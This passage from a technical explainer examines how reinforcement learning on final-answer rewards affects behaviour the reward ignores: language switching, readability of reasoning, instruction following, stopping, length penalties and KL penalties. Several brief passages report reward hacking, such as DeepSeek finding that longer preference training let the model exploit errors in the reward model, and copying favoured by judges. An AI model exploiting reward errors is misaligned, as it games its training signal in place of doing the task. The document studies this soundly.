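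The same researchers also saw a change in style while the penalty was working. They trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with β at 0.1 and 0.03 respectively. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. The share of news summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10% to 78%. The judges had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had no instructions about copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, though, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained model accurate, against 6 of 30 from the original. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying spread because it went along with accuracy, as in the credit by association described earlier. They also suspect that some judges looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy, in which case the reward favoured copying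 itself.

### Mixing and switching languages

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the first open models of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward as an equally weighted sum of a correctness score and a format score. The format score measured only whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek thought the cause might be the starting model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages.

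DeepSeek had used a weak KL penalty. The weight β was 0.001, so under the objective given earlier, a divergence of 10 nats would reduce the reward by only 0.01. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer counted earlier drift. The language could therefore change a little in each of the run's 26 periods without a large penalty in any of them. This case shows the limits of a small penalty with a moving reference, but we can't tell from it what a larger penalty with a fixed reference would have done.

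For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added to the reward the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. A response with 100% of those words in the target language would therefore earn 0.4 more reward than an otherwise identical one with 60%. DeepSeek reports that this slightly reduced performance in coding but not in mathematics, and it accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read. It warns that R1 may still reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found mixing in R1, and more of it in smaller models trained on R1's output than in the models they started from.

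*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measures the effect in much more detail. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into five languages and trained three small models on each translation with GRPO. After removing formulas, they measured the percentage of words in each response that were in the question's language. Each cell in the table gives this percentage before and after training, with the change in accuracy in brackets, in percentage points.

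| Language of questions | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8 → 0.3 (+34.3) | 95.5 → 94.1 (+7.4) | 92.3 → 92.9 (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 86.2 → 2.3 (+45.4) | 97.0 → 96.4 (+6.6) | 96.5 → 95.8 (+7.5) |
| Korean | 93.7 → 14.3 (+39.9) | 90.5 → 82.4 (+14.5) | 96.7 → 94.3 (+3.5) |
| Thai | 81.7 → 1.4 (+27.2) | 94.2 → 84.1 (+16.3) | 87.2 → 8.3 (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 75.8 → 0.3 (+37.8) | 82.9 → 0.3 (+17.1) | 98.8 → 99.3 (+0.5 in share, +4.9 in accuracy) |

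In seven of the fifteen cases the model switched almost entirely to English. OLMo 2, which learned mainly from English text, did so in every language. Every case that switched gained more accuracy than every case that didn't, though the margin between the closest two is under one point. (Another table in the same work puts Llama's starting share of Ukrainian at 97.9% instead of 82.9%, which would make the fall even larger.)

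The earlier calculation about Chinese and English, where the pull towards a language was s(1 − s) times its advantage in accuracy, probably explains this. Both factors seem to matter here. Before training, Qwen solved between 35% and 39% of the problems in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Ukrainian, against 74% in English, so switching to English offered a similar gain in all four, but only the Thai model switched. English made up about 9% of the words in Qwen's Thai responses before training, compared with 0.7% to 1.5% in the other three languages. Llama also switched only in the language where its responses initially contained the most English, which was Ukrainian. A policy that already writes some English has more successful English attempts for training to reinforce. There was only one result for each combination, so chance could also have played a part.

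For Llama in Ukrainian, the switch happened between about steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply. Further tests on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model suggest where such gains come from. Before training on Chinese questions, the model solved 36% of the problems only in English. After training, that share fell to 10%, while the share it solved in both languages rose from 46% to 80%. The researchers conclude that the model was applying its existing English reasoning to Chinese questions and had not become much better at reasoning in Chinese.

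Harder problems made switching languages more likely. Qwen kept 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on the translated grade-school problems. When the researchers added a harder set, also in Korean, the share fell to 14.5%. On MATH500, a test of more advanced problems, 2.1% of the words were Korean. Accuracy on that test was 46.7%, compared with 27.1% without the harder training problems. Supervised training on Korean solutions to the same mixture kept the Korean share above 94% on both tests and reached 30.9% accuracy on MATH500.

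The researchers tried several remedies on Llama's Ukrainian run, changing either the reward or which responses the model sampled during training. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, and a top-p of 0.8 restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability.

| Training on Ukrainian problems | Accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.8 | 82.9 |
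| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Extra reward in proportion to Ukrainian words | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Fixed bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Discarding mostly English responses | 63.8 | 88.0 |
| Temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Top-p of 0.8 instead of 1 | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Adding Korean problems | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| Adding Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5 | 79.6 |

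All but one of the remedies restored the Ukrainian. With those that did, the model scored 5 to 9 points lower in accuracy than in the run that switched to English, but still 8 to 12 points higher than before training. It therefore kept roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement without changing language. None of the remedies altered the KL penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a stronger one would have achieved a better balance.

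The proportional reward shows that a small language bonus can reverse the incentive. It gave 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 times the share of Ukrainian words. The expected reward was therefore c_U + 0.5 for a response entirely in Ukrainian and c_E for one entirely in English, where c_U and c_E are the chances of a correct answer in each language. English would have the higher expected reward only if its accuracy were more than 50 percentage points higher, but Llama's accuracy rose by only 17 points when it switched to English.

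*Think Natively* (2025) found the same trade-off in a multilingual reasoning model, M-Thinker-1.5B. Without the reward for using the question's language, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English.

Whether switching languages during reasoning counts as damage depends on what the user needs. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that forcing a model to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved its results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. English reasoning may be better for a user who wants only the answer, but not for a Ukrainian pupil who wants to learn the method.

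### Readability within one language

Text can stay in English and still become hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller give a mild example from the jargon associated with Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. They also quote internal reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, found in an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, that includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." These examples show that odd reasoning occurs in widely used models, but not which part of training produced it.

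Their own controlled experiment compares reinforcement learning with supervised training. They trained three small models without instruction training (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) on GSM8K with each method, using five random seeds for each combination, for 30 runs in all. In the supervised runs, the models learned from written solutions. In the reinforcement learning runs, the reward depended only on the last answer in the response.

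To measure readability, Sullivan and Koller cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then received each fragment, without the original question, and predicted the writing model's answer. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that answer, even when the answer was wrong. Reasoning is presumably easy to follow if these models can predict the answer from most of it.

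The researchers subtracted the supervised runs' score from the reinforcement learning runs' score at each point and took the area under the resulting curve. A negative number means reinforcement learning produced less readable text than supervised training.

| Model | Correct before training, first answer | Correct before training, last answer | Correct after reinforcement learning | Correct after supervised training | Difference in readability |
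|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The earlier explanation that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour is based on the accuracy figures. The two "before" columns count different responses, so they can be added. Before training, Qwen gave a correct first or last answer 61% of the time, and over two-thirds of its improvement could come from stopping after the answer it already had. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3%, so they had to learn much more of the task. Differences in final accuracy don't explain the result. When Sullivan and Koller chose versions of the models with similar accuracy, the readability differences were −0.28, −0.18 and +0.01.

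They also had models from different seeds read one another's reasoning. The Llama models trained by reinforcement learning were 0.17 worse at this than their supervised counterparts, and the Gemma models were 0.09 worse. This suggests that each run drifted randomly in its own direction. The Qwen models, however, were 0.56 better than their supervised counterparts.

These results have several limits. The readers were models with at most about a billion parameters, so a person might follow text that confused them. Because they never saw the question, reasoning that repeated its figures had an advantage over reasoning that assumed the reader knew them. The baseline was supervised training on tidy written solutions, so a negative number doesn't show that a model became less readable than it was at the start. Some of what the researchers count as drift may be ordinary error. In one sample, for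 example, Llama confused the price of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Three models and one set of problems are also a narrow basis for a rule about when drift occurs. The results fit the explanation, but other differences between Qwen and the other two models could also account for them.

Larger models provide evidence from actual use, but the causes are harder to isolate. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to fully coherent text for the final response. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. According to Sullivan and Koller's account of the work, removing the illegible passages considerably reduced performance, so the models apparently made some use of them.

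*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a later research note on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on the size of the R1 illegibility scores. It repeated the test with the same code and science questions, changing only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30 instead of 4.30, and no response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Both hosts apparently stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gibberish may therefore have come from the way a host ran the model rather than from its training. Hosting is a less likely explanation for the coherent final responses, which are consistent with a reward that didn't depend on the reasoning.

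### Following instructions

Users often ask for things unrelated to correctness, such as a reply in fewer than 50 words or a list with exactly three items. IF-Eval, a standard benchmark, tests whether a model follows instructions of this kind that a program can check. Its strict score is the percentage of prompts for which the response follows every instruction. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this score for R1-Zero and for each stage of R1's development. It also reports results from ArenaHard, which compares a model's replies to difficult user requests with GPT-4's.

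| Model | Training | IF-Eval | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning only | 46.6 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| R1 Dev1 | Supervised training on a few thousand conversational examples | 71.7 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1, then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | Further supervised training on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
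| R1 | Dev3, then reinforcement learning with general rewards added | 83.3 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

R1-Zero is excellent at competition mathematics and poor at following instructions. It started from a model that had never learned to follow them, and the table has no score for that model, so the results don't show that R1-Zero lost this ability during training. They do show that learning to reason did not also make it good at following instructions. The format reward taught it to use one pair of tags, which is little help when a user asks for a different layout.

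Dev1 and Dev2 allow a proper before-and-after comparison of reinforcement learning on reasoning. The training raised the AIME score by 15 points and barely changed IF-Eval, which went from 71.7 to 72.0. ArenaHard fell by 3.8 points, but AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar test of users' preferences, rose from 50.1 to 55.8. DeepSeek concluded that the training had limited influence on what users prefer. So a model that already follows instructions can go through a long period of reasoning training without losing that ability. However, the language reward and small KL penalty gave this run some protection, and a run with neither might have turned out differently.

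The largest improvements came when DeepSeek trained directly on the missing behaviour. The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general instructions and rewards based on human preferences. DeepSeek kept that part short because it found that longer training on the preference rewards could lead the model to exploit errors in them. It also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 in the final stage, after finding that higher temperatures made the text incoherent. Even the finished R1 was weaker than other models at producing output in a required structure.

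### How much of a response changes

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, found that training hardly changes the probabilities of most tokens in a response, which suggests that it doesn't disturb everything the reward ignores. The researchers took responses written by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and, at every position, compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, given the same text so far. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

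With DAPO, a training method that has no KL penalty, the trained model's divergence from the original was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions. With SimpleRL, a more conservative method, it was close to zero at over 98%. Supervised training changed considerably more positions than either. Where the trained model did differ, its most likely token was already among the original model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL.

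These results are hard to reconcile with a general decay of coherence, because a model writing garbled text would differ from the original at a large share of positions, unless the text was so repetitive that the original could predict it too. The comparison with supervised training doesn't contradict Sullivan and Koller, because they were concerned with distance from human writing and the Alibaba team with distance from the original model. Supervised training can move a model far from the original and closer to human writing.

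The same figures are much less reassuring for language switching, because a few changed tokens can redirect the rest of a response. Suppose that the original model begins its reasoning in English 1% of the time and the trained model 99% of the time. The KL divergence at that one position is about 4.5 nats, as in the earlier example where tidy and garbled solutions swapped the same percentages. After the first English word, both models will probably continue in English with similar probabilities. In a response of 1,000 tokens, 99.9% of positions could then show no change, even though nearly every response has switched language.

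The Alibaba team showed this for accuracy. While the SimpleRL model wrote its solutions, they drew the next token from the original model at points where the two models disagreed. Changing about 29 tokens per response, or 5% of the text, reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.5% to the original model's 8%. Drawing about 38 tokens from the trained model while the original wrote raised the original's accuracy to 25%. The DAPO model had gained more, and erasing its gains took about 173 tokens, or 10% of the text.

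On average, the two models differed most near the beginning of a response, where the model sets its general approach, and the difference rose again slightly towards the end. The researchers link this rise to the format of the final answer and the decision to stop.

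## Why do some models fail to stop, and others learn to?

A response ends when the model produces the stop token, so that token's probability can determine whether the text finishes after its answer or runs on for pages. Training with a final-answer reward can affect this probability because some graders accidentally reward stopping, and some training methods influence it through the weight they give to long and short responses. Many developers also deliberately penalise responses that lack an ending.

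### One token at the right moment

Suppose a model gives the stop token a probability of 0.9 after writing its answer. One response in ten continues, and if the model begins a second question, the next natural place to stop is after the answer to that question. If the stop probability is 0.9 there too, one response in a hundred reaches a third question. If the stop probability were only 0.1 at each such place, about 35% of responses would pass ten of them without stopping.

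A response that never stops is cut off at the length limit, and under some graders it can lose the point as a result. A KL penalty also discourages the model from continuing where the reference model would usually have stopped.

### Stopping to keep the last answer

Before training, the three models in Sullivan and Koller's readability experiment did not stop after answering. Their prompt contained two worked examples, each with a question, a solution and an answer after four hash signs, and then the question to solve. After an answer, the natural continuation of such a prompt is another question, so all three models invented new questions and solved those too, up to a limit of 256 tokens. Because the grader took the last answer, a correct answer to the real question usually lost its point once the model had answered an invented one.

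This is why Qwen2.5 1.5B scored only 20% by its last answer before training, against 41% by its first. Sullivan and Koller counted responses with only one answer in the last-answer score alone, so a response could count twice only if it gave several answers and the answer to an invented question happened to match. Adding the two scores therefore gives roughly what the model would have scored if it had stopped after its first answer and changed nothing else. On that basis, stopping could account for 41 of the 59 points it gained, which is the earlier estimate of over two-thirds.

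This is only an estimate of what stopping could contribute. Supervised training on written solutions that end after the answer brought Qwen to 63%, so it may have taught the model little more than when to stop. By the same count, stopping could explain 6 of Llama's 21 points and 2 of Gemma's 11.

Models that are more likely to get the first answer right have more to gain from learning to stop. Let c be the chance that the first answer is correct and s the chance that the model stops after it. If answers to invented questions never match, the expected reward is c × s. Raising s by 0.1 then adds about 0.06 to the expected reward for a model with Qwen's c of 61%, and less than 0.01 for one with Llama's c of 8%.

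### How averaging over tokens affects length

Training can also favour stopping or continuing even when the grader scores both the same, because the common form of GRPO averages the loss (the quantity that training minimises) over the tokens in each response.

Suppose two responses begin with the same 99 tokens, including a wrong answer. One stops at 100 tokens, and the other rambles on to 1,000. Both have an advantage of −1.

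| | Stops at 100 tokens | Continues to 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token after the answer | Stop token | First stray token |
| Its weight without averaging | −1 | −1 |
| Its weight with averaging | −0.01 | −0.001 |

With averaging, training discourages the stop token ten times as strongly as the stray token, so the model becomes more likely to ramble after a wrong answer. If the answer is correct and the advantage is +1, the signs reverse and training favours stopping. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in GRPO and in five widely used code bases for PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried the averaging over from earlier stages of training, where it does no harm because every text has the same length.

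The two effects can cancel because a group's advantages add up to zero. If the model is equally likely to stop after right and wrong answers, and the lengths are similar, the push towards stopping equals the push away from it. The bias arises only if the model can detect some difference between right and wrong responses, such as the confused reasoning that often precedes a wrong answer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect in GRPO as mild because correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. The effect is stronger in GSPO, a variant that limits the size of updates for whole responses at a time. Correct responses then dominate the updates, and responses become steadily shorter.

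Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with a version that divides by a constant instead of the response's length. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer after improvement in the reward had slowed. The modified version limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter without hurting accuracy. But it also dropped the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the length division.

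Two other results are consistent with this. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to grade-school problems averaged 281 tokens in an early GRPO model and 295 in a later one, while correct answers stayed at 212. The increase is small and comes from only 100 questions. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained on correct responses alone.

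Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute part of this explanation because a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. That is true of the whole response, but the weight on the single token after the answer still shrinks. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes the stop token less likely. However, it also makes every earlier token in that response less likely, and the model produced each of those instead of stopping, so we can't tell from this argument alone whether responses will get longer or shorter.

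Their more informative experiment used PPO to train a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it always got wrong, so every response earned −0.5. With their settings, the average loss is roughly proportional to 0.5 / (0.05 × T) for a response of T tokens, which is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Responses grew longer and the loss fell. This correlation doesn't prove that the loss caused the growth, because longer responses would have a lower loss whatever made them longer. But rewarded reasoning cannot have caused it, because no response was ever correct.

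Removing the averaging makes training noisier. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that the variance, or random noise, in a response's contribution grows roughly in proportion to its length. For two responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, the paper's formulas put the noise relative to the signal about 74% higher when training divides by a constant than when it averages over each response. On CountDown, a number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 81.1% accuracy with averaging and 78.1% with a constant divisor. On mathematics, the two methods differed by less than one point.

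The method that He and colleagues propose reached 84.7% on the puzzle. It keeps the weights proportional to 1/T but rescales them to a constant total. They call this unbiased, but their proof treats the lengths as fixed. Within a group, the weight of a short response relative to a long one is the same as in GRPO, so the method would not remove the bias in the two-response example.

### Improvement after the scores level off

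Wu's experiment is harder to explain, because over-generation declined even when there seemed to be nothing left to gain. Wu trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B for 93 steps on competition problems from MATH12k, using three methods of calculating the advantage. A correct boxed answer scored 1 and anything else 0. In every configuration, test scores and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in four attempts stopped improving before step 30, but the text after the boxed answer kept shrinking. Most of this text came from a few extremely long responses, which became rarer. Responses containing computer code, which tended to run on more, also became rarer.

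The 1,500-token length limit could have helped some models learn to stop, but only indirectly. It puts pressure on a model to reach its answer in time. However, Wu counted only the text after a box, and the scoring rules mention only whether a box is present and correct, not whether the response finished. Cutting off the text after the box would therefore not in itself lower the score. The limit could still have had an effect if the parameters that make reasoning shorter also make stopping more likely.

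Second answers are a more promising explanation. If the grader took the last box, as several public graders do, a response that boxed a second answer would lose its point, as in Sullivan and Koller's runs. If 2% of responses ran on and half of those lost their point, eliminating them all would raise the score by only one percentage point. On 500 test questions, at an accuracy of around 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so an unchanged score can't rule out a small reward for stopping.

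How the loss was averaged probably played a smaller part. Wu's runs divided the loss by the number of tokens in a small batch of responses, not by the length of each response. A very long response still increases the divisor, which leaves some bias, but the other responses in the batch dilute it. This bias would also encourage longer text after wrong answers, but Wu measured the text after both right and wrong ones.

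The decline in code suggests credit by association. If solutions with code were less often correct, training would make them and their long endings rarer. Self-reinforcement could also have helped, since most responses already avoided extreme over-generation.

Using a grader that scored only the first boxed answer would help to separate these explanations. If the stray text still shrank, second answers could not be the reason. For now, Wu's result shows that stopping can improve without a visible change in accuracy, but it does not show that stopping improves without any reward.

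### Penalties for a missing ending

A developer who doesn't want to rely on such accidents can penalise a missing ending directly, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. When continuing a text, their model always wrote 24 tokens, and any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed reward of −1. Summaries needed a line break between tokens 55 and 75. The researchers cut each text at the full stop or line break before showing it to human judges. They described the full stop as a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, but good enough to make the judges' task easier.

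The size of the penalty matters. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model so that the original model's texts averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A text without a full stop received −1 in place of its usual score, the same as a text one standard deviation below average. A text that would otherwise have scored −2 therefore did better without a full stop. A much larger penalty avoids this problem. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives cut-off responses a reward such as −10.

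Later RLHF programs check for the stop token, which practitioners call the EOS trick, after "end of sequence". *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reconstructs how the trick probably worked in a 2020 project on summaries of at most 48 tokens, where a summary without a stop token scored −1. One reason was that the reward model was trained to give its score at the stop token, so its score for a text without one was meaningless. Lambert describes the same combination, scoring only at the stop token and penalizing responses that run too long, as the solution to hard limits on length.

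A response avoids this penalty as long as it stops before the limit, even if it is long or contains an invented question.

For reasoning models, which may write tens of thousands of tokens, an abrupt penalty at the limit is a blunt tool. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training method of that name, phases it in. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, and a length term is added to that score. The term is zero up to 16,384 tokens. From there to the limit of 20,480 it is

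(16,384 − T) / 4,096,

where T is the number of tokens. A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct response that uses the full 20,480 tokens scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

### Should training ignore cut-off responses?

DAPO also tested leaving cut-off responses out of the update altogether, which is known as masking or overlong filtering. It argues that sound reasoning can hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and that penalising it might teach the model that the reasoning was wrong when it was only long. Filtering raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 30% to 36%. One other change brought it to 38%, and adding the gradual penalty then raised it to 41%. DAPO added the changes one after another, so these gains might differ in another order.

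In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues that masking is a mistake. Masking "is the absence of pressure", because training that ignores unfinished responses doesn't teach the model to avoid them. Users will still receive these responses. Masking may also remove a disproportionate share of difficult problems, because they tend to need the longest reasoning. And DAPO calculates the group's advantages before it removes the cut-off responses, so these still affect the scores of the others.

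That last detail means masking doesn't quite remove all the pressure to finish. Suppose correct, wrong and cut-off responses each have their own adjustable logit, as in the earlier softmax example. Let p be the share of responses that are cut off and A be their advantage, which is negative.

- With no masking, the expected change in the cut-off logit is proportional to p × A.
- With masking after the advantages are calculated, the remaining advantages have a positive sum. Training makes finished responses more likely overall, and the expected change in the cut-off logit is proportional to p² × A.
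- If the advantages come only from finished responses, they add up to zero and the expected change is zero.

DAPO's masking therefore keeps a fraction p of the original pressure. Half the pressure remains if half the responses hit the limit, but only 5% remains if 5% of them do. In this simple model, kalomaze is nearly right in the usual case, where most responses finish.

The experimental evidence is less clear. kalomaze's main example is Open-R1, a project by the company Hugging Face. It used masking, and its test results worsened while rewards rose. Its developers reported that larger batches solved the problem. kalomaze doubts this, but concedes that too many factors varied to prove masking was responsible. According to the documentation of the software used for DAPO, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without masking.

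He and colleagues compared the options more directly on the CountDown puzzle. Masking produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest, as one would expect from the incentives. Neither improved accuracy, and He and colleagues suggest that the penalty left the model too little room to explore. DAPO did gain from masking, but with a much larger model on harder problems, and only compared with a run that penalised every cut-off response. Masking may well help when the limit interrupts a lot of useful reasoning, but it is a poor way to teach a model to stop.

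### What length penalties do to accuracy and reasoning

Some developers go further and penalise length even in responses that finish. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared several such methods on three models, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. One method gives a correct response the reward

1 − α · σ((T − mean) / standard deviation),

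where the mean and standard deviation describe the lengths of correct responses to the same question, and σ is the function from 0 to 1 introduced earlier. A wrong answer scores 0. With α at 0.4, a correct response of average length scores 0.8, one that is a standard deviation shorter 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer 0.71. Another method subtracts an amount proportional to length and makes the charge larger on questions that the model usually gets right, so that hard questions can still receive long answers.

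Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. For Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best penalised model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the model trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The same pattern appeared on programming tasks. The pattern did not hold for Qwen3-1.7B, which did as well without a penalty as the best penalised version, or slightly better.

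Longer responses did not simply make the models worse at finding the right answer. Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each question and checked whether the most common answer was correct. This measure kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy fell. Invented figures for two questions, with ten responses to each, show how that can happen:

| | Short responses | Long responses |
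|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 9 correct | 6 correct, 4 different wrong answers |
| Question 2 | 2 correct, 8 with the same wrong answer | 4 correct, 6 different wrong answers |
| Ordinary accuracy | 55% | 50% |
| Questions where the most common answer is correct | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In this example, the answers vary more among the long responses, but the correct answer is still the most common one on both questions. A length penalty would suit someone who reads a single response, but someone who takes a vote among many responses might do better without one.

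Fatemi and colleagues report that a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 used 3,518 tokens on average for correct answers on a mathematics test and 11,519 for wrong ones. This gap doesn't show that shortening the reasoning would have corrected the wrong answers, because difficult questions lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes.

The effect on reasoning depends on which tokens the model cuts. DAPO's developers found that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which can be removed without harm. But a penalty on total length treats the tokens in a useful check the same as those in a stray question. A model could use fewer tokens by looking for spelling mistakes one paragraph at a time instead of word by word, and miss some as a result. It could also leave out parts of a program that the user wanted returned unchanged. An ordinary KL penalty can have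 a similar effect because it accumulates with each token. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that it may prevent a model from learning to reason at length.

A developer concerned only with over-generation could penalize the number of tokens after the answer, which Wu measured, without penalizing the reasoning. A model could then avoid the penalty by putting its boxed answer at the very end of the stray text.

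## How does a KL penalty protect unrewarded behaviours?

If the reward depends only on the final answer, the best possible policy under a KL penalty answers correctly more often than the reference model, but words and formats each answer as the reference model does.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective, J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), is

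π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. So under the best policy, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by Z. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this in three steps:

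1. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives r(y) = β · [ln π*(y) − ln π_ref(y) + ln Z].
2. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the terms in ln π_ref(y) and leaves J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The policy has no effect on β · ln Z. The divergence KL(π ‖ π*) is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the one best policy.

A final-answer reward takes only two values, so the factor is exp(1/β) for every correct response and 1 for every wrong one. Any two responses y and y′ with the same extracted answer have the same factor, which cancels when one divides their probabilities:

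π*(y) / π*(y′) = π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′).

If the reference model writes the tidy solution to the primes question nine times as often as the run-on one, so does the best policy. Now write π(a) for the total probability of all responses from which the grader extracts answer a. These responses share a factor too, so π*(a) is π_ref(a) times that factor, divided by Z. Dividing π*(y) by π*(a) gives

π*(y | a) = π_ref(y | a).

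Given the answer, then, the layout, language, length and ending of a response all follow the same distribution as in the reference model.

The divergence itself splits into two parts, which makes the result less surprising:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = [divergence between the two distributions of answers] + [average divergence between the responses, given the answer].

A policy can increase its reward by changing its distribution of answers. Changing how it writes a given answer increases the KL divergence without increasing the reward, so the best policy doesn't do it.

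When β is 0, this preference disappears and, as Dymetman points out, all policies that are always correct tie. Any positive β breaks the tie. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the reference model restricted to its correct responses, which has the smallest divergence from the reference of any always-correct policy.

This property holds for either direction of the KL divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the best policy for a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two models. The factor has a different formula, but it is still the same for responses with equal rewards.

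### A worked example

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and is tidy 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. Let β be 0.25. The factor for correct responses is exp(4), or about 54.6, and Z is 0.3 × 54.6 + 0.7 ≈ 17.08.

| Response | Reference model | After multiplying by the factor | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tidy | 27% | 14.74 | 86.3% |
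| Correct and untidy | 3% | 1.64 | 9.6% |
| Wrong and tidy | 63% | 0.63 | 3.7% |
| Wrong and untidy | 7% | 0.07 | 0.4% |

Accuracy rises from 30% to about 96%, and the response is still tidy 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.959 · ln(0.959/0.3) + 0.041 · ln(0.041/0.7) ≈ 1.0 nat.

The KL divergence of 1.0 nats comes entirely from the change in accuracy. The penalised objective is 0.959 − 0.25 × 1.0 ≈ 0.71, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. A policy with the same accuracy that was tidy only half the time would add the 0.51 nats calculated earlier to its divergence, which would lower its objective by about 0.13.

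The penalty also limits how far accuracy can rise on hard questions. The best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), whatever the starting odds. If the reference model were correct only 1% of the time, the same β would raise accuracy to about 36%.

### When tidiness and correctness are linked

The result covers only responses with the same answer, so the overall rate of a behaviour may still change. For example, the reference model might be tidy in 60% of its correct responses and 95% of its wrong ones, perhaps because its successful attempts contain more checking and crossing out.

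| | Reference model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 96% |
| Tidy, among correct responses | 60% | 60% |
| Tidy, among wrong responses | 95% | 95% |
| Tidy, among all responses | 85% | 61% |

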